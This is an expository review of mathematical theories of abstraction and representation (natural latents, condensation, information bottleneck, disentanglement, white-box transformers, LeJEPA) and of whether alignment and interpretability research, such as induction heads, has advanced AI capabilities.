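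Condensation gives each filing system a score, which is a kind of test. Eisenstat proved that any two systems close enough to the best possible score contain roughly the same concepts, filed under roughly the same questions.

The minimum isn't always reachable. For example, no filing system is perfect for two coin flips and whether they match, which was also a problem case for Ruthenis's shortest description. The score counts only the text that the clerks fetch, not the time they spend following any instructions in it. Demski lists this neglect of computing time among the theory's main weaknesses, and Kirchner points out that Eisenstat's forty pages of mathematics contain no algorithm.

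Demski suggests that researchers could apply condensation to the activity inside an existing network, to get features that are easier to interpret, or design new networks that organise information this way from the start. In a later post, *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski describes the theory as giving an "optimization target", something to push a system towards, and as a picture of how a mind might manage its memory.

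A commenter under the review suggested a more immediate application. Some AI systems already store documents in a database with tags or summaries, much like the notebooks. A memory organised by condensation might be faster to search and easier for people to inspect. This may be the most direct way for the published theory to improve capabilities, but the gain would probably be modest, since engineers can already improve their tags by trial and error.

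Kirchner has gone furthest in applying the score to real networks. Kirchner ran 50,000 short stretches of text through a language model, recorded the model's internal activity, and then broke that activity into features in several ways. One was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity using only a few features at a time. Another was principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which the activity varies most. Random directions served as a control.

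On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. On the openings of children's stories, it scored higher than principal component analysis, which scored higher than random directions. This order was the same in a small network and in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The autoencoder's top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".

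The order changed when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first in a list. Identifying that word takes 5.6 bits, and each method could use four yes-or-no features to describe it. Each of the sparse autoencoder's features picked out a single word, and four such features carry only about 0.56 bits in total. Principal component analysis used features that each covered about a fifth of the words, and four of those can carry up to 2.9 bits. Principal component analysis correctly received the better score, which Kirchner had not expected.

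This is encouraging evidence that the score measures something real, but the experiment didn't produce a new way to find concepts. It used existing methods to find them, and condensation only ranked those methods. On random stretches of web text, every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing the words separately. Kirchner attributes this to indexing concepts by word position, which means little in a stretch of text that starts at random. The number of possible tags also doubles with every extra word, so 50 words have about 10^15. Kirchner had not yet checked the theory's central claim, that two high-scoring sets of features agree with each other.

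Kirchner mentions training a model directly on the score and says this sounds "either elegant or completely cursed", but had not tried it by April 2026. There is no public sign that anyone has since.

Eisenstat's own list of open problems, *Research directions in condensation* (2026), also suggests that the theory is at an early stage. One problem is to find less artificial examples than the current one, in which each observation is the sum of a few dice rolls and the concepts are the biases of the dice. The neatest version of the agreement theorem also needs concepts to be well separated, and concepts in ordinary scenes often overlap. For example, a tree and one of its big branches may not be well separated, because someone who can't see the area around the branch may be unable to work out the tree's overall shape.

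### Why information theory gives no algorithm

Natural latents and condensation both measure everything in bits, which don't capture how much computation it takes to extract the information. Jenner and colleagues illustrate this with a one-way permutation, a scrambling rule that is easy to apply but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to undo.

A toy version scrambles the numbers from 1 to 10. It takes a number, multiplies together that many twos, divides by 11 and keeps the remainder. The number 6 gives 64, which leaves a remainder of 9. Each number from 1 to 10 comes out exactly once, so a 9 can only have come from a 6.

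Anyone can undo this version by trying all ten numbers. But suppose a suitable prime number more than 600 digits long replaces the 11. A computer can still scramble a number in a fraction of a second, while no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer unscramble it within a human lifetime. In the notation for natural latents, with X for the original number and f for the scrambling rule:

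I(X; f(X)) = H(X)

The scrambled number contains all the information in the original. In practice, someone who has only the scrambled number can't get the original back.

The translation theorem guarantees that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, but that function may be impossible for anyone to compute. Similarly, the theory might imply that a developer's huge dataset has a compact summary, but finding it could still take longer than the age of the universe.

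The tests don't help with this either. Scrambling a natural latent with a one-way permutation preserves its information, so the result satisfies mediation and redundancy exactly as well as the original. Under the definition, for example, an encrypted temperature reading is as natural as a plain one.

Real networks are unlikely to settle on encrypted readings, because training improves a network in small steps and can find only solutions that those steps lead to. A commenter under Wentworth's 2025 update argued that a theory of learning has to account for this. If a solution has 1,000 pieces that are useless until all are in place, training can find it only by luck. If the solution can be learned in chunks that each help a little and have at most 50 pieces, the time needed depends mainly on the largest chunk. The commenter had not fully worked this out. Another commenter, under the review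 by Jenner and colleagues, asked which abstractions a learner could acquire with a feasible amount of data and computation.

Jenner and colleagues note that a version of information theory already allows for limited computing power. Some of the theorems might carry over to it easily, or adapting them might take a lot of new work. A theory that explained which summaries training can reach, and how quickly, would be much closer to a learning algorithm than anything published so far. It would also explain why training succeeds or fails, which would obviously interest AI companies.

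### Attempts to compute abstractions

Wentworth had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated environments by about mid-2022. He and Jeffery Andrade both tried the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. People who watch it soon notice gliders, five-cell patterns that move diagonally across the grid, so it seems like a good test for a method of finding high-level objects. Wentworth reported that the calculations basically didn't work.

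He had more success with a small network that generates handwritten digits, for which he calculated a "local" version of natural abstractions. But the standard for success was low, as he later explained that he had aimed to move anything in the image in any natural way.

Wentworth and David Lorell set a higher standard in late 2023. They planned to build a product and learn from users' reactions how well the theory worked and what to fix. The product was an image editor that would change natural latents inside a standard image generator, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head without disturbing the rest of the picture. They tried the easiest approach at every step, hoping it would either work or fail in an informative way. After three or four months it had done neither, and they came to regard the project as a major mistake.

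They also spent several weeks in 2024 applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. Fluids have structure at many scales, from the overall flow down to tiny eddies, and people who write simulators have to choose by hand which summaries to keep at each scale. Wentworth thought a simulator that found the right summaries by itself would ideally make all existing ones obsolete. By the end of the year, the project had produced nothing notable.

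A few months of work by two people is weak evidence about what a large company could do with the same ideas. Still, Wentworth and Lorell know the theory better than anyone, and if it were nearly ready to use, they would probably have achieved more with it.

The choice of projects also raises concern about spillover. The obvious way to test a theory of abstraction is to use it to build something that beats existing tools, which is a capability gain even if the builders only wanted feedback. An image editor is a fairly harmless example, but a general method for simulating complicated systems would be a much bigger step.

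### The missing pieces

Wentworth's 2025 update lists what the theory still needs, including an account of representation. The theory explains much more about what information has to pass between the parts of a system than about what form that information should take. Wentworth suspects that technical diagrams offer a clue, since everything from electronic circuits to software dependencies is drawn as boxes joined by lines, and he wants to know whether that format is fully general.

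One commenter thought the pattern had more to do with people. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need too many arrows for anyone to understand. If the commenter is right, a theory based on the diagrams people do draw would describe what humans can follow, and an AI might be able to follow much more.

A planner would need the laws that relate high-level variables, but these are still missing too, as is an efficient way to work them out from low-level behaviour. There is also no general way to generate realistic details from a summary. For example, someone who knows the temperature of a gas might want a realistic arrangement of the molecules in one small region. That arrangement depends on conditions at the region's edge, and nobody knows how to generate realistic conditions there either. Wentworth once hoped to prove that the details,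 given the summary, always follow a fairly simple family of formulas. He later told Jenner and colleagues that the proof was wrong and that he thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false.

Filling any of these gaps would help both alignment and capabilities. If researchers knew what form concepts take, they would know what to look for inside an AI, and engineers would know what to build into one. Laws for high-level variables might let people predict what an AI would do after they changed one of its concepts, and would also make a world model better for planning. A way to fill in details would let people turn an AI's concept into concrete examples and check that it means what they think. Image and video generators also fill in details, as would the simulated worlds in which AI agents might practise.

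The existing proofs and tests are of little use to a company, but most of what would make them useful to alignment researchers would also make them useful to everybody else. The risk therefore grows as the theory matures. The publications so far seem to have done no harm, but that is weak evidence that the next ones will be harmless. Wentworth doesn't discuss this risk in the update, but it follows from his list.

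How fast the risk grows depends on the methods developers already have. Image generators produce convincing detail without any theory of how to do it, and large networks learn workable representations that nobody designed. A new theory would have to work better than these methods before a company had much reason to adopt it. Alignment researchers have fewer good substitutes for a theory, so even a partial one might help them more, if it was reliable enough for their purposes.

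The order in which researchers fill the gaps could also matter. Wentworth describes two ways forward. One is to start from physical systems and work out which summaries suit them. The other is to start from trained networks and look for general laws about how patterns in the data end up inside them, ideally without needing to know the patterns in advance. If the second succeeds, it could produce a finder before anyone has a learner, which would be the better order for alignment. But if researchers found a law describing how training puts concepts into a network, developers might also be able to use it to put them there with less training.

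## Have earlier theories of representation improved machine learning?

Researchers have been trying to define mathematically what makes an internal representation good since at least 1999. They have turned several of the definitions into training objectives or network designs and compared the results with methods that engineers found by trial and error. The methods based on theory have usually performed slightly better or slightly worse. None of the theories has produced a large advance in AI capabilities, although work on the newest one is moving quickly.

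These cases test only two of the four ways a theory of abstraction might add capability: rewarding a network for the right summary and building the right structure into it.

### The information bottleneck

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defined the relevant information in a signal as the information it provides about another signal. If the first signal is a photograph of a face, the second might be the person's name. A good summary of the photograph is a short code that keeps as much information about the name as possible and drops the rest.

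Call the input X, the target Y and the summary Z. The learner looks for the Z that maximises

I(Z; Y) − β I(Z; X)

The first term is the number of bits the summary gives about the target, and the second is the number it holds about the input. β sets how much each extra bit about the input must add about the target to be worth keeping. If β is 0.001, keeping another 100 bits about the photograph is worthwhile only if they add more than 0.1 bits about the name.

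Jenner and colleagues think one variant of the bottleneck has quite a similar motivation to Wentworth's mathematics. The main difference is that someone has to choose the target for a bottleneck, while in a natural latent each part of the system acts as a target for the others.

The original method works by repeatedly re-estimating tables of probabilities, which is practical for grouping words but not for training a deep network on images. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, found a way round this 17 years later. Their first network turns each image into a bell curve with its own centre and width, and draws a random point z from it. A second network guesses the label y from z. Training minimises

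−log q(y | z) + β KL( p(z | x) ‖ r(z) )

The first term is large when the second network gives the correct label a low probability. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here the bell curve for the image and a fixed standard one, r. If every image produced the standard curve, z would contain no information about the image. Penalizing the distance between the curves therefore limits how much information z contains, and the penalty takes little computation to calculate.

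Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. An ordinary network got 1.38% of them wrong and the bottleneck network 1.13%, which is 25 fewer mistakes. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, got 1.34% wrong. A method that penalises overconfident guesses got 1.36% wrong in their tests, but its inventors had reported 1.17%. The bottleneck network made four fewer mistakes than that, and chance alone would typically change the count by about ten. Alemi and colleagues said the results were not state of the art.

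They also had to find β by experiment, because the theory didn't give its value. Errors rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, because the summary then held less than 3.3 bits, the minimum for telling ten digits apart. The best networks kept somewhere between 10 and 100 bits, several times that minimum.

Better ways of estimating information helped a little more. *MINE* (2018) reduced the error to 1.01%, compared with 1.06% for the earlier method with similar added noise. *Deep Deterministic Information Bottleneck with Matrix-based Entropy Functional* (2021) reported 1.13%, compared with 1.17% when it reran the 2016 code. These are improvements of four or five images in 10,000 on a benchmark that was already close to solved. The bottleneck is still used. For example, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds it as a training term for networks that predict named concepts before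 giving an answer.

### Does the bottleneck explain deep learning?

In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby went much further, claiming that ordinary deep networks carry out the information bottleneck on their own. They reported that during training a network first takes in information about both its input and its target, then spends much longer discarding information about the input. They thought this compression was why deep networks work well on new data. If so, a method that compressed faster might have been very valuable.

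Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with the original code, then changed only the network's units, from tanh to ReLU, which is more common in practice. A tanh unit's output always lies between −1 and 1. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and otherwise passes the input on unchanged, so its output has no upper limit. With ReLU units, the second phase disappeared, and the networks still worked well on new data.

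Part of the explanation is how the experimenters measured the information. They sorted each tanh unit's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. As training strengthens the connections, almost every input pushes the unit to one extreme or the other, so most outputs fall in the two end bins and the measured information drops to about one bit. With ReLU units, the outputs keep spreading out. Without bins or added noise, the information in such a unit would generally be infinite, so the measured value depends on the choice of bins or noise, which has nothing to do with how the network operates.

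Saxe and colleagues also removed the randomness that was supposed to drive compression from training, and the tanh networks compressed just as much. But they found some support for the intuition behind the bottleneck. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, networks lost information about that part while they were learning the rest, with no separate phase.

Defenders of the theory replied that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", according to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), which reviews the dispute. Their objection had some merit. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) used bins that adapt to the network and found some compression even without tanh-like limits. However, only compression in the last layer was associated with better results on new data. *The Information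 Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a network that compressed its input but still did badly on new data, and concludes that any link between compression and performance on new data is not a simple causal one.

Since then researchers have used the bottleneck largely to describe existing networks. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) reinterprets one of the techniques that Alemi and colleagues' method had competed against. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) compares trained language models with the best trade-off the theory allows. Calculating that trade-off requires the ideal summary of language for predicting the next word-piece, which, like natural latents, is exactly defined but hard to compute. The paper calls finding it "a problem that ordinarily requires a large language model". The calculation worked for vocabularies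 of up to 50,000 word-pieces and began to fail beyond that.

### Disentangled representations

A picture of a chair depends on the chair's colour, its size and the angle of the camera. A disentangled representation stores each of these in a separate number, so that changing one number changes only that property. Many researchers expected such representations to help AI systems learn new tasks from fewer examples, which is also one of the main gains people expect from a theory of abstraction.

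The usual way to look for them, called β-VAE, resembles the bottleneck without labels. The second network has to reconstruct the whole picture x from the summary z, and training minimises

−log p(x | z) + β KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z | x) is the bell curve for one picture, and the standard curve p(z) has independent coordinates. Raising β should push the network towards storing independent things in separate coordinates. Several related methods penalise dependence between coordinates more directly.

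Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this can't work in general. Suppose a picture depends on two independent factors, z₁ for size and z₂ for brightness, and each follows a standard bell curve. Now define

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new variables, a and b, are also independent, each follows a standard bell curve, and together they describe exactly the same pictures. But changing the size changes both a and b. No one can tell from the pictures alone whether the real factors are size and brightness or a and b. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. A method can find the right factors only if it makes some assumption about the data.

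Natural latents avoid part of this problem, because the way the world divides into parts supplies an extra assumption. But reversibly mixing a natural latent's contents, as in the encrypted temperature reading, produces another latent that is just as natural. If two frames of a video share an object's size and colour, the definition requires the summary to contain both, but not as separate numbers. Condensation might do better here, since it organises concepts by the questions they help to answer, and size and colour help to answer different questions.

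Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the methods worked in practice despite the theorem. They trained more than 12,000 models by running six methods, with six settings each and 50 random starting points per setting, on seven sets of simple images such as toy cars and coloured shapes. Repeating the work on one graphics chip would take about two and a half years.

The choice of method accounted for 37% of the variation in how disentangled the results were. Method and setting together accounted for 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. There was also no good way to pick the best runs without already knowing the true factors. When the researchers chose the setting that scored best on one set of images and used it on another, with a different measure of disentanglement, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly picked one only 54.9% of the time.

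They tested whether disentanglement helps with learning from few examples by training simple classifiers to use the models' summaries to name the factors in each picture. They divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000, so accuracies of 60% and 80% would give a score of 0.75. More disentangled models did not reliably score higher.

This is a negative result about the benefit that matters most for spillover, but the images were very simple, the only task was to name the factors, and most of the models weren't well disentangled. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), softened the claim to say that disentanglement does not "necessarily" reduce the number of examples needed. Locatello and colleagues recommended helping the methods with extra information, such as which pictures belong together or the order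 of frames in a video. A theory of abstraction might offer help of this kind.

### White-box transformers

Yi Ma's group at Berkeley went further and derived the design of a whole network from a theory. They start with the number of bits one would need to store a collection of vectors to a given precision, which they call the coding rate. For N vectors of dimension d, placed side by side in a table Z and stored with an error of about ε, the average rate per vector is

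R(Z) = ½ log det( I + (d / Nε²) ZZᵀ )

The determinant grows with the volume the vectors fill, so widely spread vectors have a higher rate. On this theory, a good representation spreads out the whole collection while keeping each group of similar things in its own small, flat region.

In a simplified two-dimensional example, half the vectors lie along a horizontal line and half along a vertical one, and each group has a variance of 1 along its line. With ε at 0.1, storing all the vectors as a single collection takes 6.7 bits per vector. Storing each group separately takes 3.8 bits, a saving of 2.8. If both groups lay along the same line, storing them separately would save nothing. The network should make this saving as large as possible.

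Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, add a preference for vectors with few non-zero entries. The full objective is to maximise

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

Rᶜ is the rate when one codes the vectors using a set of flat regions U, and ‖Z‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. Each layer of the network improves this objective a little. Yu and colleagues worked out what a layer would have to do and got something very like a transformer. Attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input, resembles a step that compresses the vectors, and the other half of the layer resembles a step that makes them sparser.

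They called the resulting network CRATE and trained it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With about 22 million adjustable numbers, CRATE reached 70.8% accuracy. An ordinary vision transformer of nearly the same size, which handles an image as a grid of patches, reached 72.4%. With about 6 million adjustable numbers, CRATE scored 66.7% and the ordinary transformer 71.5%. The largest CRATE had 78 million and scored 71.3%, slightly less than the ordinary transformer with about 6 million. After further training on four smaller image collections, the scores of the two 22-million networks were closer, and CRATE scored slightly higher on the flower collection.

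Yu and colleagues deliberately used the simplest version of every component. They wanted to look inside the network and check that it did what they had designed it to do, not to beat well-tuned transformers. In most layers the vectors became more compressed and sparser, as the theory predicted. This is useful for interpretability, but the theory came six years after the transformer and did more to explain its design than to improve it.

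*Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (2024) raised the accuracy to 83.2% and 85.1% for two model sizes, after making three changes to the design and first training the models on a much larger image collection. These scores show that the approach can scale, but they aren't comparable with the 2023 scores because of the extra data.

Researchers have also added the coding rate to DINO, a method that engineers developed by trial and error. DINO trains a network to match the output of a teacher, which is a slowly changing copy of that network. *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization* (2025) rewards the network for a high coding rate, which keeps its summaries spread out. This version still uses the teacher, so it combines a principle with an existing trick.

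### LeJEPA

DINO is one of several methods that train a network on unlabelled images. The network receives several views of each photograph, such as different crops, and learns to give them similar summaries. The easiest way to do this is to give every photograph the same summary, which makes the network useless. Engineers call this collapse and prevent it with techniques such as DINO's teacher network.

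*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaced the tricks with a theorem about how a network's summaries should be distributed when their future uses are unknown. According to the theorem, they should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction.

Equal spread is safest for linear rules because, for a given total spread, it minimizes the random error in the fitted rule. That error is proportional to the sum of one over each coordinate's variance. For summaries with two coordinates, if both variances are 1, the sum is 2. If they are 1.8 and 0.2, the total spread is the same but the sum is about 5.6, so the error is nearly three times as large. Balestriero and LeCun get the bell shape from a similar argument about methods that predict from nearby examples.

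Comparing a cloud in hundreds of dimensions with a Gaussian would normally take too much data and computation. They project the cloud onto many random lines and check each one-dimensional shadow against a bell curve, a procedure called SIGReg. Training minimises

λ · SIGReg + (1 − λ) · (disagreement between views)

*Var-JEPA* (2026) explains how SIGReg relates to the bottleneck. The average penalty in a bottleneck network like the one from 2016 is exactly the sum of two amounts: the distance between the whole cloud of summaries and the standard bell curve, and the number of bits each summary holds about its input. SIGReg controls only the shape of the cloud and does not penalize the information in the summaries.

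LeJEPA takes about 50 lines of code. Balestriero and LeCun used it to train around 50 existing network designs without altering them, and all reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy on a ten-category version of ImageNet. The training loss also closely tracked how useful the finished network would be. With many earlier methods the loss doesn't track this, so developers need labelled data to tell whether training is going well.

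On the full ImageNet, LeJEPA reached 79% accuracy with a very large network, while I-JEPA, an earlier method from LeCun's group that relies on a teacher, had reached 79.3% with one of the same size. On eight smaller image collections, a LeJEPA network with 304 million adjustable numbers averaged 79.5% when it could use all the labels. An I-JEPA network twice that size averaged 78.5%, and an improved version averaged 80.7%. With one labelled example per category, LeJEPA was slightly behind both I-JEPA networks. LeJEPA made 100 passes through the training data and I-JEPA made 300, but LeJEPA processes eight crops of each image, so computation probably fell by less than the number of passes did.

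This was a better result than the earlier theories had produced. A method derived from a principle roughly matched a carefully engineered one, and it was simpler and needed less adjustment. But work the following year complicated the explanation.

### What other researchers found in 2026

In an independent test published in November, *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found that SIGReg is a weak check. They built batches of 256 summaries that filled only 48 of the intended 64 dimensions, and SIGReg accepted all the batches as Gaussian. It also accepted 90% of batches that filled only 32. Larger batches helped, but more random lines didn't.

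They also argued that the target itself is wrong. When a photograph is ambiguous, perhaps because the animal is half hidden, its summaries are less consistent from one crop to the next. The disagreement term multiplies each photograph's inconsistency by the square of its summary's length. Suppose two photographs have inconsistencies of 0.1 and 0.4, and one must get a summary of length 1 and the other a summary of length 2. The terms add up to 0.8 if the clear photograph gets the longer summary and 1.7 if the ambiguous one does. Training therefore gives ambiguous photographs shorter summaries. In a true Gaussian cloud, length would be independent of direction, so the two halves of LeJEPA's objective conflict.

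Das and Chaudhari compared several versions of the method on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. SIGReg reached 78.9% accuracy, and a method that enforced the full Gaussian target more accurately reached 80.0%. When they stopped requiring length and direction to be independent, accuracy rose to 81.0%. PolarReg, a refined version of this looser rule, reached 82.4%. So part of the theory was useful, but the network did better without the independence requirement.

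They also compared the methods on the full ImageNet, using a simple classifier on top of each finished network. VISReg in the table is another variant of LeJEPA.

| Method | Where its defence against collapse came from | Network size | Passes through the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Trial and error | Base | 400 | 78.2% |
| iBOT | Trial and error | Base | 400 | 79.8% |
| LeJEPA | Theory | Base | 100 | 72.1% |
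| LeJEPA | Theory | Large | 100 | 75.6% |
| VISReg | Theory | Large | 400 | 77.0% |
| PolarReg | Theory, loosened after testing | Base | 400 | 76.7% |
| PolarReg | Theory, loosened after testing | Large | 400 | 78.8% |

PolarReg reached VISReg's final accuracy in 86 passes instead of 400, a big improvement within one family of methods. But iBOT, a 2021 method, still did better than any method in that family, and with a smaller network. When Das and Chaudhari tested the trained networks on other image collections, PolarReg was roughly level with the older methods.

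*Drive vs. Decay* (2026) tested SIGReg on its own by adding it to I-JEPA and keeping the teacher. This increased the number of dimensions the summaries effectively used from 107 to 186. The paper's own method, ResidualPred, did better, and combining the two did better still. Other follow-ups, such as *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026), already use LeJEPA as their baseline.

### How much might a more complete theory change?

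When these theories beat trial and error, the gains were about as large as those engineers often get from ordinary tuning. Lack of interest from companies doesn't explain why the gains were so small. Alemi's whole team worked at Google, as did several of Locatello's colleagues, and LeCun and Balestriero worked at Meta when they wrote LeJEPA. A company could still have found a better use for one of the theories and kept it secret, but there is no public sign of that.

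The delay between a principle and a working method has ranged from 17 years for the information bottleneck to none for LeJEPA, whose theorem and training method appeared together. Other researchers greatly sped up LeJEPA's method within a year. The delay seems to depend on whether somebody has found a quick way to approximate the principle. Natural latents don't yet have one, so they may stay harmless for years and then become useful within months. Trying out a principle is also getting easier. Das and Chaudhari used Anthropic's coding agent to write part of their training and evaluation code and to check their proofs.

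Four theories are a small sample, and choosing different ones would make the record look less reassuring. Diffusion models, which are behind many image generators, came from a mathematical account of how to turn noise back into data one step at a time. Researchers proposed the idea in 2015, and by about 2020 it was producing excellent images. But that theory was about how to generate data, and Yu and colleagues point out that diffusion models don't by themselves provide a compact or interpretable representation.

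A finished theory of abstraction is meant to supply an assumption about how the world is organised, which none of the four earlier theories attempted. Each of them describes a general property of good summaries, such as being short, independent or evenly spread. A round Gaussian cloud, for example, is the same target for galaxies as for dogs, so the network still has to learn from data what each is like. For the 20 parts with a hidden switch, none of these properties would help an engineer find the switch faster. The theorem by Locatello and colleagues implies that no general property of this kind can be enough without an assumption about how the world is organised. If a theory of abstraction were correct and easy to compute with, it could reduce the amount of data that training needs, whereas the earlier theories mostly made training tidier.

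But a complete theory can also fail to help. CRATE accounts for nearly every operation in the network, and it did worse than the transformer it was meant to explain. LeJEPA improved when Das and Chaudhari relaxed its central requirement. Real images don't fit either theory exactly, and forcing a network to satisfy a slightly wrong theory makes it less accurate. A theory of abstraction could reduce accuracy in the same way, particularly for concepts that have only approximate natural latents, as most everyday ones probably do. The best guess is therefore that the next principle somebody manages to build will bring a modest gain, with a small chance of a much larger one if it turns out to describe the data well.

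## Has alignment research advanced capabilities before?

Developers have used results from safety research in major AI systems at least twice. In 2022 engineers used a finding about how language models continue patterns to design a cheaper kind of model, and some of the largest models anyone can download now contain components closely related to one in that design. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which alignment researchers began developing in 2017, helped produce ChatGPT. In both cases other people were working towards similar results, so the safety research probably brought the gains sooner rather than making them possible.

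### Induction heads

A transformer's attention consists of many units called heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, described pairs of heads that work together to continue repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later reaches "the cat" again. The first head has already added information to each word about the word before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". The second head uses this information to find "sat" and makes it a more likely continuation.

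Olsson and colleagues argued that these induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this for one artificial task. Switching off the induction heads reduced two small language models to guessing and severely impaired a third, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

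The finding was useful to engineers because attention takes a lot of computation. It compares each word-piece with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, but in 2022 such models were clearly worse at language than transformers.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two toy tasks to find out why. In the marker task, a model reads 30 symbols and has to recall which one followed a special marker. In the pairs task, it reads letters paired with numbers and has to recall the number that goes with a given letter. After a 2, c 4, b 3, d 1 and then a, for example, the right answer is 2. Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve tasks like these accounts for most in-context learning.

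The older state space models did badly on both. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models couldn't remember what came just after a particular symbol or compare symbols in different places. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part shifts recent inputs along by a step so that each symbol arrives with the one before it, which is roughly what the first head in Anthropic's pair does. Another part multiplies signals to check whether two symbols match.

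| Design | Marker task | Pairs task | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% | – |
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

A model with a perplexity of 21 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word-piece as if it were choosing among 21 equally likely ones, so lower is better. H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, which suggests the weakness found with the toy tasks was real.

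But Fu and colleagues also tried hybrids that kept two ordinary attention layers. The H3 hybrid reached 19.6 and a hybrid of the older Gated State Spaces design reached 19.8, so both beat the transformer. H3's lead over Gated State Spaces shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2 once the attention layers could do the copying.

Interpretability research contributed only partly to H3. Fu and colleagues took the toy tasks from work on induction heads, but they loosely modelled the layer on linear attention, an existing approximation to attention that takes less compute. Much of H3's speed came from a new algorithm for running this kind of model on graphics chips.

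Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach a few months later in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They used a larger set of toy tasks, again drawing on interpretability research, to identify three properties of attention that a replacement would need. One was that the operation should depend on the text instead of being the same for every input. Their model matched a transformer with 335 million parameters, with 20% less training computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, the new layer ran 100 times as fast as an optimised version of attention.

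### What became of these designs

The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) called H3 a real-world example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical, although its writer thought the design was unlikely to become state of the art. Lawrence Chan, one of the three reviewers of Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, replied that earlier papers had also credited interpretability for advances in capabilities. As far as Chan knew, none of those advances had lasted as models grew.

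Chan became less confident the following year, after reading about Mamba, a successor that H3 designer Tri Dao helped create. Mamba matched good transformers for a given amount of training computation and generated text much more efficiently. In March 2024, Chan wrote that this line of work was the strongest argument that interpretability had concrete capabilities externalities, but still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, because studying models on toy tasks was not a new idea.

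Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced the transformer, but H3's shifting step caught on in a slightly different form called a short convolution, which gives each word-piece a weighted blend of its own information and that of the few before it. *Mamba-3 Part 1* (2026), by Mamba's developers, describes the short convolution as a core component of most good models of this kind. It traces the component partly to H3 and, through H3, to Anthropic's induction heads.

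Short convolutions have since reached very large models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI developed a layer called Kimi Delta Attention, which includes short convolutions according to hfviewer (2026), a website that charts model designs. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined this layer with ordinary attention in a model with 48 billion adjustable numbers. It beat a full-attention model trained in the same way, needed up to 75% less memory to store the earlier text, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million word-pieces of context.

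Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on the same layer. According to Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026), 69 of the 93 main layers use Kimi Delta Attention in both K3 and its successor, K3.1 Pro. Chan's 2023 observation that no such advance had survived scaling is therefore out of date.

It is harder to say how much the short convolution itself contributes. The memory saving comes mainly from replacing attention, which engineers were trying to do long before anyone described induction heads. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, has four short convolutions in every layer, but Raschka points out that the company published no test of what they add.

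Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, did run such tests on smaller models. Removing the short convolution from Mamba-2 reduced its performance to that of a simpler and weaker design. Adding similar "Canon layers" to the simpler design made it match or outperform Mamba-2. In the 2026 instalment, these layers account for 0.07% of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model.

The component is valuable, but engineers would almost certainly have found it without Anthropic's help, because some already had. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) describes an evolutionary search program at Google that modified the transformer and tested about 25,000 variants. Most of the improvement came from two changes, one of which was a short convolution inside attention. With all the changes, a model with 500 million adjustable numbers needed 4.2 times less computation to match a standard one. *Primer*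 came out the year before Olsson and colleagues' paper, and its search used no theory of how models copy patterns.

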